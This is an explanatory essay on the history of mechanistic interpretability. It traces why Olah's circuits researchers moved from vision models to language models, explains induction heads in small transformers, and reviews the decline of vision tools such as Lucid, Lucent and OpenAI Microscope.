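Some of the other authors had come with Olah from OpenAI, where they had worked in the part of the company that built language models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described Tom Brown as the lead author of GPT-3. He credited another co-author of the new paper, Jared Kaplan, with leading work on scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves as it grows. Olah now worked every day with experts on large language models, and most of the people who knew the vision tools best were at another company.

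Olah had more influence than the head count suggests. He developed the paper's basic ideas, discovered the mechanism that became its best-known result and wrote the first draft. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a video he made after leaving Anthropic, Nanda called the paper a team effort and gave special credit to Olah, Elhage and Olsson. Anthropic recruited most of its team from outside the thread, but Olah, one of the thread's leaders, taught them its approach.

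In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) traced part of this inheritance from vision through the field's name. Olah had coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a classifier's answer. The distinction made sense in computer vision, where saliency methods dominated, but language researchers had been examining neurons and attention patterns for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe complained that the newcomers did not engage with these language researchers and sometimes reinvented their methods.

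In 2021, Olah praised existing research on BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and called himself an amateur in the area. But he doubted that the research had yet produced the bottom-up explanations he trusted most, in which researchers look at what a network contains before deciding what to search for.

Anthropic's team continued to change. *Circuit Tracing* had 27 authors, only four of whom had also co-written the 2021 paper: Olah, Tom Henighan, Andy Jones and Tom Conerly.

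### Did the change of subject come before the pause?

The main dates are these:

- March 2020: Distill publishes the first article of the Circuits thread.
- December 2020: Olah leaves OpenAI.
- March 2021: Distill publishes "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks", a study of a new OpenAI vision model.
- April 2021: the last articles of the Circuits thread appear.
- 2 July 2021: Distill pauses.
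- December 2021: Anthropic publishes its first transformer paper.

Papers appear months after the research behind them, so the group may have turned from vision to language before its last vision paper came out in April and before it lost its journal in July. Olah did his work on "Multimodal Neurons" while he was at OpenAI, so he had finished it by December 2020.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that he had switched to language models "very recently". He also said that he mostly published in Distill, and he recommended its chat channel to newcomers, which suggests that the journal was still open. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that a colleague had edited the episode together from several sessions, so these remarks may come from different days. They are still consistent with Olah switching in the first half of 2021.

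Two other accounts support an early date for the move to language models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and Olah decided to apply interpretability to language when they left OpenAI to start the company. He was looking back after four years, which can make a decision seem clearer than it was. But *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021, also said that the framework grew out of about a year of conversations and experiments.

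Olah almost certainly moved to language models before Distill paused, probably by several months, so the pause did not push him out of vision. Cammarata and Goh's move is harder to date because the clearest evidence of it is from 2023.

### Multimodal neurons

The vision research was still producing surprising results when Olah left it. "Multimodal Neurons" was about CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. The researchers found much the same features in CLIP's early layers as in other vision models, which Olah took as further evidence for universality. They also found neurons in its late layers that were far more abstract than any they had seen before.

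One neuron responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to a picture of his written name. Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". A "morning" neuron responded to alarm clocks and breakfast foods such as pancakes. Neuroscientists had found similar cells in people, including one that responds to the actress Halle Berry's face and to her name.

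Some of these neurons respond to both an object and its written name, so a written label might mislead the model. The researchers put a note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP identified the apple as an iPod. Olah suspected that the fault might be easy to fix. He valued the experiment mainly because it turned a claim about neurons into a falsifiable prediction about the model's behaviour.

This work suggests that researchers still had models worth studying with the vision tools. CLIP was new and important, and the tools helped reveal something unexpected in it. However, the researchers concentrated on a version of CLIP whose image-processing half was a convolutional network, so their success didn't show that the same tools would work on a transformer.

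"Multimodal Neurons" also brought the group closer to language before anyone left. CLIP had learned from text and could read text in images. Olah thought its late layers were doing something close to linguistic processing. He also concluded that the researchers could not have done the project without access to a state-of-the-art model.

### Olah's reasons

Olah thought that large models were probably the greatest source of risk from AI in the foreseeable future, and he expected companies to keep building them unless something dramatic happened. He also thought they differed in kind from small models. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions when they demonstrably had the right answer, a fault that researchers cannot observe in a small model that struggles to write a coherent sentence.

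If that is right, Olah argued, safety researchers can either study models that other people have built or join an organization that builds its own. He estimated that those who waited would be one to three years behind. The models are expensive to run and need special software. Few people know how to use them, and outsiders cannot easily join a project that is still under way.

The delay would depend on where someone worked. At a company that trained large models, a safety team outside the training effort might be only six months to a year behind. An academic lab with a few graphics processors would face the longest delay. Olah presented these figures as his own estimates and cited no measurements.

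He had two further arguments for working on large models. If they proved so dangerous that the world ought to slow down, someone would need to study them to produce convincing evidence. And if they could be made safe, they might help with poverty, disease and other existing harms.

Wiblin raised the objection that a safety company building large models might speed up a dangerous race. Olah replied that the benefit depended on more than the share of effort a company spent on safety. If one lab spends 5% of its effort on safety and Anthropic spends 50%, but access to large models makes safety research 20 times as effective, then access matters more than the difference in effort. Olah made up the figure of 20 as an illustration, so the example explains his argument but isn't evidence for it. He also took the worry about racing seriously, and said that a company's behavior might matter more than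 the size of its models.

These arguments favor language models because the largest models of the time were language models, but none of them is specifically about text. Olah told Wiblin that a careful researcher could open up almost any neural network and probably find something new, and he did not argue that image classifiers were an exception. He thought progress on language models was one of the directions that might have more impact.

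A listener asked Olah whether circuits research would carry over to language models. He said that this was hard to answer without trying, and that people could reasonably be sceptical until someone had shown it, but he saw no fundamental obstacle. He and his colleagues had already worked out a couple of simple circuits related to meta-learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from the text it is given, and he said that "it actually seems quite easy."

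This early success may have persuaded him to keep working on language models, but it cannot be why he started, because it came afterward.

### His doubts about scale

Olah was more worried about the size of language models than about their working with text, and leaving vision made the size problem far harder. He said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, the numbers that training sets, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. InceptionV1, a vision model with roughly 7 million parameters, is about 140 times the size of that circuit, and a language model with 100 billion parameters is two million times the size.

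He gave several reasons for hope:

- Features may become clearer in better models. Olah cited research by Jacob Hilton, who had found that a network's features became easier to interpret when it trained on more varied data.
- Circuits contain repeated patterns. Many curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, so a researcher who understands one understands them all. This had simplified the curve circuits about fiftyfold.
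- Networks may have larger structures, comparable to the tissues of a body. A researcher could use these to find the part of a model that deals with, say, social reasoning, and then examine only that part in detail.
- Society could pay more people to do the work. Olah thought that having 1,000 people audit important models was not a crazy idea.

Of these, only the fiftyfold reduction is quantified, and it would shrink a gap of two million to 40,000. Olah put his optimism somewhere above 50% and called himself "probably slightly delusionally optimistic".

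He also considered having AI systems do the analysis. He thought this was a good fallback but not his favourite option, because it would combine two immature lines of research and he preferred people to understand the models for themselves. Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI soon had GPT-4 explain neurons. According to Amodei, Anthropic eventually also used an AI system to label the features it had found in its Claude models.

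Polysemantic neurons also troubled Olah, who did not know whether they would become rarer as models grew. A larger model has more neurons, but it may also have more concepts to store.

Despite these doubts, Olah switched to language models before anyone had properly tested whether the circuits approach would work on them. His decision is good evidence that he thought language models were more important, but little evidence either way about whether the vision tools were obsolete.

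### What made small transformers easier to study

Elhage and colleagues began with models so simple that they could write out the whole computation. These models had at most two layers and contained only attention, whereas GPT-3 has 96 layers and alternates attention with feed-forward (MLP) layers.

A language model first breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A matrix E turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. Each later layer computes a result from this vector and adds the result to it. Elhage and colleagues called the running total the residual stream. At the end, a matrix U turns the total into a score for each possible next token.

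Since the layers communicate only by addition, researchers can calculate one layer's direct effect on any later layer by multiplying two sets of weights. The circuits researchers had done something similar with InceptionV1, but had to ignore a ReLU in the middle, which sometimes misled them. The residual stream contains no ReLU. It does involve a rescaling step, which Elhage and colleagues set aside because they could mostly absorb it into the neighbouring weights.

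An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently. A head calculates its result for position i as

h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that position i gives to position j. The matrix V selects information from xⱼ, and O writes it into the residual stream at position i. Two other matrices, Q and K, determine the shares. Where a head looks and what it copies therefore depend on separate sets of weights, which researchers can study separately.

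Elhage and colleagues then built up from the simplest case, a model with no attention layers, which computes UE. Its output depends only on the current token, so it can at most learn which tokens tend to follow which others, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

With one attention layer, the scores at position i become

UE tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ U Oʰ Vʰ E tⱼ

where tⱼ stands for the token at position j and h numbers the heads. The model is now a sum of separate paths from input to output, one of which skips the attention layer while each of the others runs through one head. A researcher can turn each head into two large tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One gives the strength with which each token attends to each other token. The other gives the effect of attending to a token on the scores for what comes next.

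Together the tables describe patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier token A and the current token B make C more likely. The theory also predicts a characteristic mistake. A head that learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" will also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because both "in" and "at" make it attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay".

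With two layers, heads in the second can use the results of heads in the first. Elhage and colleagues found that some pairs worked together to continue repeated sequences. Suppose the text so far is A B A, and the model must predict what follows:

1. A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. At B, it records that the previous token was A.
2. A head in the second layer starts from the current token, A, and looks for a position whose record matches it. It finds B.
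3. The second head copies B, so the model predicts B.

They called the second head an induction head. A model with one attention layer cannot form one, because the second head depends on the first head's record. Induction heads explain how these small models learn from the text they are processing, and they are probably among the simple circuits Olah mentioned in his interview. The team later found a programming error affecting one diagram. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads, but the basic mechanism remained.

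The method becomes unwieldy as models grow. A model with two layers of 12 heads each has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair, or 169 in all. A third such layer would bring the total to 2,197. The paths are also easy to analyze only because the models have no MLP layers, which apply a non-linear function that researchers cannot simply multiply through.

Elhage and colleagues called their omission of MLP layers a major weakness. They had made much less progress studying these layers in ordinary transformers. MLP neurons are the part of a transformer most like the neurons of InceptionV1, so the methods of the Circuits thread should have carried over most directly to them. A few neurons near the start of the models responded to groups of similar phrases, but most were difficult to interpret. Amodei recalled that the great majority responded to jumbles of unrelated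 words and concepts.

The team's early success on language models came mainly from studying attention heads, which InceptionV1 doesn't have. Studying individual neurons, as the team had done with vision models, worked badly. This supports the view that part of the vision approach didn't suit language models, but the team learned this only after switching to them.

### Mathematics, employers and GPT-3

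The timing also limits how much the mathematics can explain. By Amodei's account, the choice of language came first and the mathematical work followed in 2021. Small attention-only transformers were tractable, which explains why the team started with such odd models and why its first paper was about attention. That tractability may also have kept people interested when the neurons proved so difficult.

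The small models are also a problem for Olah's argument about delay, because a university could have trained a two-layer transformer without anyone founding a company. Anthropic's researchers were also running experiments on large models at the time, which influenced their ideas. Access to large models may have helped them decide what to look for, but other researchers did not need it to check the results.

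Anthropic's plans are a better explanation. Olah expected the company to train large models and make them safe, and he hoped that customers would eventually pay for systems they could trust. Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on computing. It had an obvious use for research that explained language models, and much less use for another study of InceptionV1. But as a founder, Olah helped make the plans that shaped his research, so it is difficult to separate his own view of the risks from his employer's needs.

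Where the researchers worked doesn't fully explain the move either. OpenAI was already building language models when Olah's team chose to study image classifiers there, and some of his colleagues later switched to language models without changing jobs.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in mid-2020, fits the timing better. Saphra and Wiegreffe named it as one of the models whose success drew many researchers into language. It could have influenced both the people who left OpenAI and those who stayed, and it was a concrete example of the large models that worried Olah. He did not name GPT-3 as his reason, so this is an inference from the dates and his comments about the largest models.

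Olah co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a widely read research agenda, in 2016 and kept studying image classifiers for another four years, so concern about safety alone would not have been enough to move him to language models.

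## How did the rest of the field's attention turn to language models?

Researchers began moving from vision to language models after GPT-3 appeared in 2020. The courses, software and reading lists that later brought newcomers into mechanistic interpretability were mostly about language models, and many of these newcomers had never worked on vision. Research on image models continued, but largely in other groups and with other methods.

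Saphra and Wiegreffe tell much of this history in *Mechanistic?*. They sympathize with the language researchers who were there first, but credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

### When machine learning mostly meant images

Saphra had examined the papers from ICML 2020, a leading general machine learning conference. Over three times as many of them cited CVPR, a computer vision conference, as cited any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where many language researchers publish. Saphra and Wiegreffe concluded that the field regarded vision results as core machine learning and language as one of its applications.

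The count is rough, and it covers machine learning as a whole, not just interpretability. A paper on a general method may cite CVPR only because it tested the method on photographs, and important work on language models also appeared outside the ACL conferences. Still, a factor of three is large enough to suggest that an image classifier was the most ordinary subject Olah's team could have chosen for the circuits project in 2020. By 2024, researchers who wanted to work on vision had to explain why.

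### The language researchers who were already there

Language researchers had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference, and in 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

Researchers studying language models already had several methods. They had linked attention heads to grammar and single neurons to sentiment, and had trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties such as a word's part of speech from a model's activations. By 2020 they had found serious problems with probes. Some probes seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones.

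Circuits research had been a new approach in computer vision, but according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it continued existing work in language. They acknowledged that the work on induction heads went further, because earlier researchers had described predictable heads one at a time, while Anthropic's team explained how two of them work together.

The people who followed Olah's team into language models formed a separate community. Many came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They joined because they believed that language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publication because they thought it would help others build more dangerous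 systems. Many language researchers therefore didn't know that this community was growing, and the newcomers may have assumed that language researchers weren't interested because they were absent from the forums.

One result was confusion about who had invented which techniques. In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited activation patching to a paper from that year, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained that a new paper on controlling language models had ignored about five years of research.

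The newcomers' motive probably hurt vision research more than their neglect of older language research did. People who entered the field because language models might be dangerous had little reason to start with an image classifier from 2014.

### Training, grants and guides

MATS, which began in 2021, became a key entry point for people from outside machine learning. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe named Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Future of Life Institute among the funders. At many elite universities, students could discuss existential risk and interpretability over a free meal. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, observed that people who had not yet started a doctorate were most excited about interpretability.

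This is good evidence that mechanistic interpretability gained money and recruits, but weaker evidence that these went more to language than to vision, because Saphra and Wiegreffe did not break down the grants or trainees by the kind of model studied.

At least one vision project also got help from MATS. Sonia Joseph, a doctoral student at the Mila research institute in Montreal, developed software in her supervisor's lab and in the MATS community for studying vision transformers. Nanda advised her. She presented the software in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024) and invited others to join her. Most of the funders she thanked were Canadian research bodies that support her lab, along with the Bank of Montreal. She mentioned none of the three charities above. They may have preferred language models, or she may never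 have applied.

Guides and courses had a clearer bias. Popular introductions began their reading lists on language models with papers from 2021 or 2022, so readers could miss the earlier language research. Joseph advised people who wanted to study vision to get a strong foundation in language-model interpretability first, and recommended a curriculum called ARENA. This was sensible advice, since the best teaching material covered language models, but a student who follows it will learn how to do a language project before attempting a vision one.

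Joseph also published a list of open problems in vision, sorted by difficulty. Beginners could look through the images that most activate each neuron, and more experienced researchers could search for a visual counterpart of the induction head. Such a list saves a student weeks of looking for a manageable question. Joseph's appeared in March 2024, more than two years after Anthropic's first paper on transformers.

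### Software and Anthropic's influence

To study a model's internals, researchers must record its activations during a run and often change them. The software library TransformerLens made this easy for language models, and Joseph adapted it for vision transformers as Prisma. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Prisma* that good tools and publicly available models had helped drive progress in studying language models, and that a lack of both had held back similar work on vision models.

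They were presenting a toolkit, so they had reason to emphasize the lack of one. A lack of tools also can't explain the original move. In 2020 vision researchers already had Lucid and OpenAI Microscope, but Olah and his colleagues still switched to language models. Better software for language models came later and probably helped keep researchers working on them.

Anthropic's papers had a similar effect. In 2023 its researchers reported promising results from using sparse autoencoders to separate a language model's features. Saphra and Wiegreffe cited 11 follow-up works from 2024 alone, and described this as typical of how Anthropic's research becomes a focus for the community. One of the 11 was an announcement that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, was releasing sparse autoencoders for every layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. Researchers could then study that model's features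 without training an autoencoder themselves.

Workshops gave the new community deadlines and an audience. Its members preferred creating their own to joining BlackboxNLP, and ICML hosted one on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. By 2025 CVPR had a workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision. According to Joseph's website, she and her colleagues presented Prisma there.

The evidence suggests that GPT-3 and concern about dangerous language models started the shift, and that courses, software and follow-up papers reinforced it. A small early lead for language models could have grown this way even if the vision tools had worked well. But most of the evidence is examples, and without numbers comparing work on vision and language, it is hard to say how large the lead became.

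### What a fair count would need

The most direct measure would be the number of interpretability papers on vision and on language in each year, from before the Circuits thread through 2025 and 2026. Several choices could distort such a count:

- **Where to look.** ACL papers would favour language and CVPR papers would favour vision. A count needs both, as well as the general machine learning conferences. It also needs blogs and forums, where the mechanistic interpretability community published most of its work until mid-2023.
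- **What to include.** Searching for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" would miss research from before 2020 and many later vision papers that never use the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using it in four ways, from a strict requirement to identify causes inside a model to a label for the entire field.
- **How to classify the models.** Convolutional networks, vision transformers, image generators and language models that accept pictures should have separate categories. Otherwise a study of how a chatbot reads photographs could count as vision, language or both.
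- **What to compare with.** Research on language models grew enormously after 2020. If vision interpretability grew more slowly, its share would fall even though more people were working on it than before. The count should therefore give absolute numbers as well as shares, and compare them with the total number of papers on each kind of model.

Timing would matter more than the totals. A shift in attention would better explain a fall in the share of work on vision if the fall came before anyone had tested the old tools on newer vision models. If it came only after a series of failed tests, problems with the tools would seem the likelier cause. Even then, papers are an imperfect measure of effort, because a forum post may take a weekend and a paper on circuits may take a team a year.

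### Must interpretability researchers study vision?

Joseph's 2024 post started an argument over whether neglecting vision was a mistake. She wrote that interpretability had to keep up with the models companies were releasing, such as Sora, which generates video, and Gemini and Claude 3, which accept images as well as text. She expected artificial general intelligence to be multimodal too, handling several kinds of input, and she called building up research beyond language "crucial" for safety.

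She was right about the models, but her argument supports some kinds of vision research better than others. In one common design for a multimodal language model, a vision transformer turns a picture into vectors, and a small network called an adapter converts these into input the language model can use. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reported that the visual information matches the language model's own features better in the middle and late layers than in the early ones, although the adapter delivers it at the start. This discovery required giving the model images, but it also required language research, because the researchers described the visual information in terms of the language model's features. The safety argument gives little reason to go back to a standalone classifier such as InceptionV1.

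Research on text can also reveal something about how a model represents visual concepts. In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's finding that a single feature responds to eyes in faces made of typed characters, in SVG drawings and in prose in several languages. But all of these inputs are text, so the finding does not show whether the model handles photographs the same way.

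### Will methods for language carry over?

A commenter on the Alignment Forum thought that studying vision was a reasonable way to diversify research but objected to the word "crucial", arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared Joseph's position to insisting that fusion engineers study how to build plants outside the United States when nobody has built a working plant anywhere. The commenter thought researchers should check whether other kinds of data pose extra obstacles, but saw little reason to expect a method that solved the problem for language to fail on vision.

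Joseph replied that she mostly agreed, apparently with this objection, and might present the project differently in future. Others disputed the claim that the field had achieved nothing useful. One commenter said that researchers had now explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn from the text it is given. Two replies disagreed, and one of them said that induction heads were a big part of the explanation but that the subject was still confusing. Even a complete explanation would not show that interpretability can do a practical job better than other methods, which was the standard the sceptics proposed.

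Whether methods carry over is a question for experiment, and the early evidence is mixed. Joseph wrote that many techniques transfer cleanly because vision transformers are so similar to language models. She also described differences that cause trouble:

- In most language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. An induction head depends on this order, because it looks back for an earlier occurrence of the current token. In an ordinary vision transformer every patch can attend to every other, so it is unclear what induction would mean.
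- A language model scores a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 tokens, which researchers can use to work out what a middle layer is leaning towards. An ImageNet classifier has only 1,000 classes for everything a picture might contain. One of Joseph's vision transformers labelled some children "abaya", a kind of robe, and the middle of a green apple "bagel".

Causal experiments are also harder to design for images. To find out which activations matter, a researcher can run a model on a normal input and a corrupted one, then copy activations between the two runs. Corrupting text may only require replacing one name with another, but a picture has no equally obvious part to swap. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by MIT, Rudman attributed the neglect of multimodal models to a lack of effective ways to corrupt images, and presented a new method.

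Rudman's explanation is technical, so it counts against the idea that attention alone decided what people studied. But it applies to multimodal models, and the circuits researchers already had other ways to test causes in InceptionV1, such as setting the weights of a curve detector by hand. His solution also supports both sides of the argument, because the general method did carry over, as the sceptic expected, but only after separate work on images.

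The fusion comparison has another weakness. If nobody has shown that interpretability is useful, researchers have a reason to look for the domain where that is easiest to show, which may not be language.

### Could image models be easier to learn from?

A second commenter argued that image models could teach researchers things that would later help with language. Capable image models are much smaller than comparable language models, so there is less to explain. The commenter's example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator that is capable but tiny by the standards of language models.

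Researchers also know the ideal output of some image models. An image autoencoder compresses a picture and reconstructs it, so its ideal output is the original picture. But nobody knows exactly what probability a language model should give each possible next word, which makes it hard to tell an important detail of the computation from an error.

These advantages may not solve the hardest part of the problem, because knowing what a network should output does not tell a researcher how the network produces it. InceptionV1 was also small by later standards, and the circuits group still could not overcome the difficulty posed by its polysemantic neurons.

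In an April 2026 talk recorded by Bau Lab (2026), an interpretability research group, Rohit Gandikota recalled hearing that everyone was working on language models because they were easier, while basic problems in vision remained unsolved. He was repeating someone else's opinion, apparently about AI research in general. That opinion is compatible with the view that a small image model can be easy to take apart, because building a good one may still be difficult.

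The second commenter's most original argument was that researchers tend to look for the ready-made concepts that language supplies. For example, they search for the circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence because grammar already has a term for it. A language model may also use categories that are useful for predicting text but that no human has named. The commenter suspected that researchers dismiss such features as uninterpretable, and thought that working on image models would force them to face the problem, because people recognize far more in a picture than they can put into words.

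This argument applies mainly to models that generate or reconstruct images. The commenter conceded that classifiers might be different, since people choose their categories in advance and one would expect features such as a floppy-ear detector. Joseph agreed with the general point and suggested that language might be the special case, because people have already divided the world into convenient pieces before they write about it.

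The lack of names is also a practical disadvantage. A yellow patch on a picture of a goldfinch could stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", and a researcher who cannot settle on a label will struggle to show that it is wrong. The second commenter's hope would have better support if someone developed a way to study unnamed features in images and then used it to find something new in a language model. In 2024 the hope was a reasonable conjecture that justified some research on image generators, but it did not show that the field as a whole had its priorities wrong.

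### The vision research that continued

Some vision researchers solved the problem of names by borrowing them from language. CLIP, the OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, places both in the same space of vectors, so that a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". Joseph described several projects that exploit this in a later post, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*. (A VLM is a vision-language model.)

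One of them came out in 2022, the year after Distill paused. Oikarinen and colleagues introduced CLIP-Dissect, which uses the shared space to label individual neurons in vision models. In 2024 Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt did something similar for the attention heads of CLIP's own vision transformer. Their method, TEXTSPAN, works as follows:

1. Run many images through the model and record what one attention head outputs for each.
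2. Convert a large bank of written descriptions into vectors with CLIP's text encoder.
3. Choose the description whose vector accounts for the most variation in the head's outputs.
4. Choose further descriptions in the same way to account for the variation that remains.

The result is a short list of phrases for each head. Some heads specialized in colours, others in shapes or locations. Gandelsman and colleagues also used this knowledge to change the model's behaviour by removing heads that relied on misleading cues.

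TEXTSPAN assumes that a head's output uses roughly the same directions as the model's final output. Joseph cited evidence that this becomes true only around the ninth layer of a 12-layer vision transformer, so the labels may be unreliable for earlier layers. The original method also needs a model that learned from captions. In 2024, Balasubramanian and colleagues extended it to other vision models by learning a linear map that takes those models' internal contributions into CLIP's space. The resulting labels inherit any biases CLIP has.

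Bai and colleagues treated the task as caption writing. Their 2024 method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses AI models to describe a neuron in words and generate new images to test the description. Joseph had tried a similar approach with collaborators and found it unreliable. When they showed GPT-4 pictures of frogs in which a neuron was responding to the leaves, GPT-4 kept describing the frogs.

These methods label a neuron or head but, unlike the circuits project, don't work out from the weights how the network computes it. Vision interpretability therefore survived the circuits group's departure better than the study of vision circuits did. The methods also rely on models that learned from text, so even researchers who stayed with images benefited from progress in language.

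Companies also continued to study images. When Joseph joined FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, as a visiting researcher, she found that the lab had long done its own kind of interpretability and that most people there were unfamiliar with mechanistic interpretability. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduced a tool that lets people edit pictures by changing the features inside an image generator.

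Goodfire found those features with a sparse autoencoder, the method Anthropic had popularized on language models. *Gazing in the Latent Space with Sparse Autoencoders*, a project on image features that began in collaboration with the company Krea, cites Anthropic's work as a direct influence, and a fair amount of its code is based on earlier implementations, including OpenAI's.

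## Which vision tools fell out of use, and which were kept?

The software that circuits researchers used to make pictures from vision models received little maintenance after spring 2021, and OpenAI Microscope had gone offline by August 2025. Researchers kept using dataset examples, with passages of text instead of photographs. Neuronpedia, a website for studying language models, now has a page for each feature, much as Microscope had one for each neuron.

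Feature visualization still works on convolutional networks. Several people have repaired the old code or rebuilt parts of Microscope, and in 2026 one of them published a new browser for the neurons of InceptionV1.

### Telling obsolescence from neglect

A tool is technically obsolete if it no longer works, or cannot be applied, on the models people study. A neglected tool would still work, but people have stopped using and maintaining it. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

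- If a tool is obsolete, researchers who try it on newer models should get poor results, even after they repair the code and adjust the settings.
- If a tool is neglected, few researchers should have tried it on newer models, and its software should have decayed. Once someone repairs the software, it should still work on the older models.

Broken software is weak evidence by itself that a tool worked poorly. Researchers often stop maintaining code when a project ends, whether or not the tool disappointed them. An old program that made good pictures may crash today only because someone changed a library it depends on.

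Language models are a poor test of these predictions because they take text. Feature visualization adjusts pixels a little at a time, and words can't be changed gradually in the same way. When researchers move from image classifiers to language models, a tool that needs pixels becomes obsolete by the definition above, even if it works as well as before. The change of attention would then have caused the obsolescence.

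Testing the old tools on a vision transformer avoids this confusion because the model still takes images. If the tools give clear results, the new architecture did not make them obsolete. If they fail after a serious attempt, researchers would have had to replace them even without the move to language.

Release histories and code repositories show when maintenance of the vision tools stopped, but they don't establish conclusively which tools fell out of use and which were kept. The repairs people have made since then show whether the methods still work on older networks.

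### Lucid

Lucid, the feature visualization library that Google released in 2018, generated all the pictures in Microscope. Olah, Schubert and many others developed it, and OpenAI was helping to maintain it by April 2020. Like Distill, it depended on volunteers, and its developers warned in the README that they could not provide much technical support.

Lucid's last release, version 0.3.10, came out on 19 March 2021. In a note preserved on SourceForge's *Lucid* (2021), the maintainer called it the "first release in a while" and said it was mainly meant to check that the publishing system worked. The maintainer evidently expected to release more. Olah had left OpenAI three months earlier, but the words "in a while" suggest that releases had already slowed while the team was still studying vision, so his departure may not fully explain the neglect.

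That release also added CLIP, then a new model. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that many of the classical techniques applied directly to CLIP. Using feature visualization and dataset examples, the researchers found most neurons in their chosen version easy to interpret. CLIP is the last new model Lucid's maintainers are known to have adapted it to, and Lucid worked well on it, though the version studied was mostly convolutional.

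OpenAI also published separate code for reproducing some of the CLIP pictures. Its entry in the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms, *openai/clip-featurevis*, dates the last change to 21 March 2021, two days after Lucid's last release.

Lucid's main technical problem was its dependence on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Google released version 2 in 2019, but the official version of Lucid did not support it. The README gave a command for switching back to version 1 in Colab, Google's service for running notebooks in a browser, but Colab later stopped supporting that command. The owner of one Lucid fork, a separate copy of the code, gave this as the reason for modifying the library to run on TensorFlow 2.

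The change at Colab affected beginners most. Lucid's developers recommended Colab in the introductory notebook because it required no setup. Anyone can still read the notebook, but it probably won't run on Colab without changes. This is software decay, since neither InceptionV1 nor feature visualization had changed.

According to Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow/lucid*, the last change to Lucid's repository was on 6 February 2023. By January 2025 the repository had been archived, though the exact date is unknown. People can still read and copy the code, but they can't submit changes or report problems. The repository had 85 unresolved issues and about 4,700 stars, which are bookmarks left by users. The stars show that many people were once interested in Lucid, but they don't measure current use. PyPI's *lucid 0.3.10*, a page in the main index of Python software, still offers the final version for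 download.

### Lucent

By 2020 many researchers preferred PyTorch to TensorFlow. Swee Kiat Lim, one of the Circuits thread's nine authors, soon adapted Lucid for PyTorch under the name Lucent, and Tom Lieberum later wrote its documentation and developed it further. Lucent had no formal connection with OpenAI.

Lucent had nine releases between 21 May 2020 and 1 May 2021, according to piwheels' *torch-lucent* page. Its releases stopped about six weeks after Lucid's, although different people ran it and it did not depend on TensorFlow. Lieberum went on to study language models, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a 2023 paper of his on attention heads.

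Lucent's developers did not abandon the code completely. Ecosyste.ms' *greentfrapp/lucent* dates the last change to 21 March 2025 and does not mark the repository as archived. Lucent's documentation describes the project as under active development, which is hard to reconcile with four years without a release.

Other people have had to repair *Lucent* themselves. The owner of one fork wrote that the original seemed to be abandoned and no longer worked with Colab's default libraries, probably because of newer versions of PyTorch and Kornia, an image-processing library. The owner hoped to fix this and make the code simple enough for teaching.

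A second *Lucent* fork came from someone already using the library to study vision models. The changes include a way to visualize a single branch of an InceptionV1 block and a correction that brings one of the optimization targets closer to Lucid's original behaviour. Someone who makes such small corrections probably finds the library's images useful. The code for TVSD, a neuroscience dataset, also includes a copy of Lucent. Lucent thus kept some users after its releases stopped, mostly people who still worked on vision.

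### OpenAI Microscope

OpenAI wrote that visualizing models systematically, as it did for Microscope, could take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. The first set of models had hundreds of thousands of neurons and many quirks, and according to a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), OpenAI found it harder than expected to make everything run smoothly.

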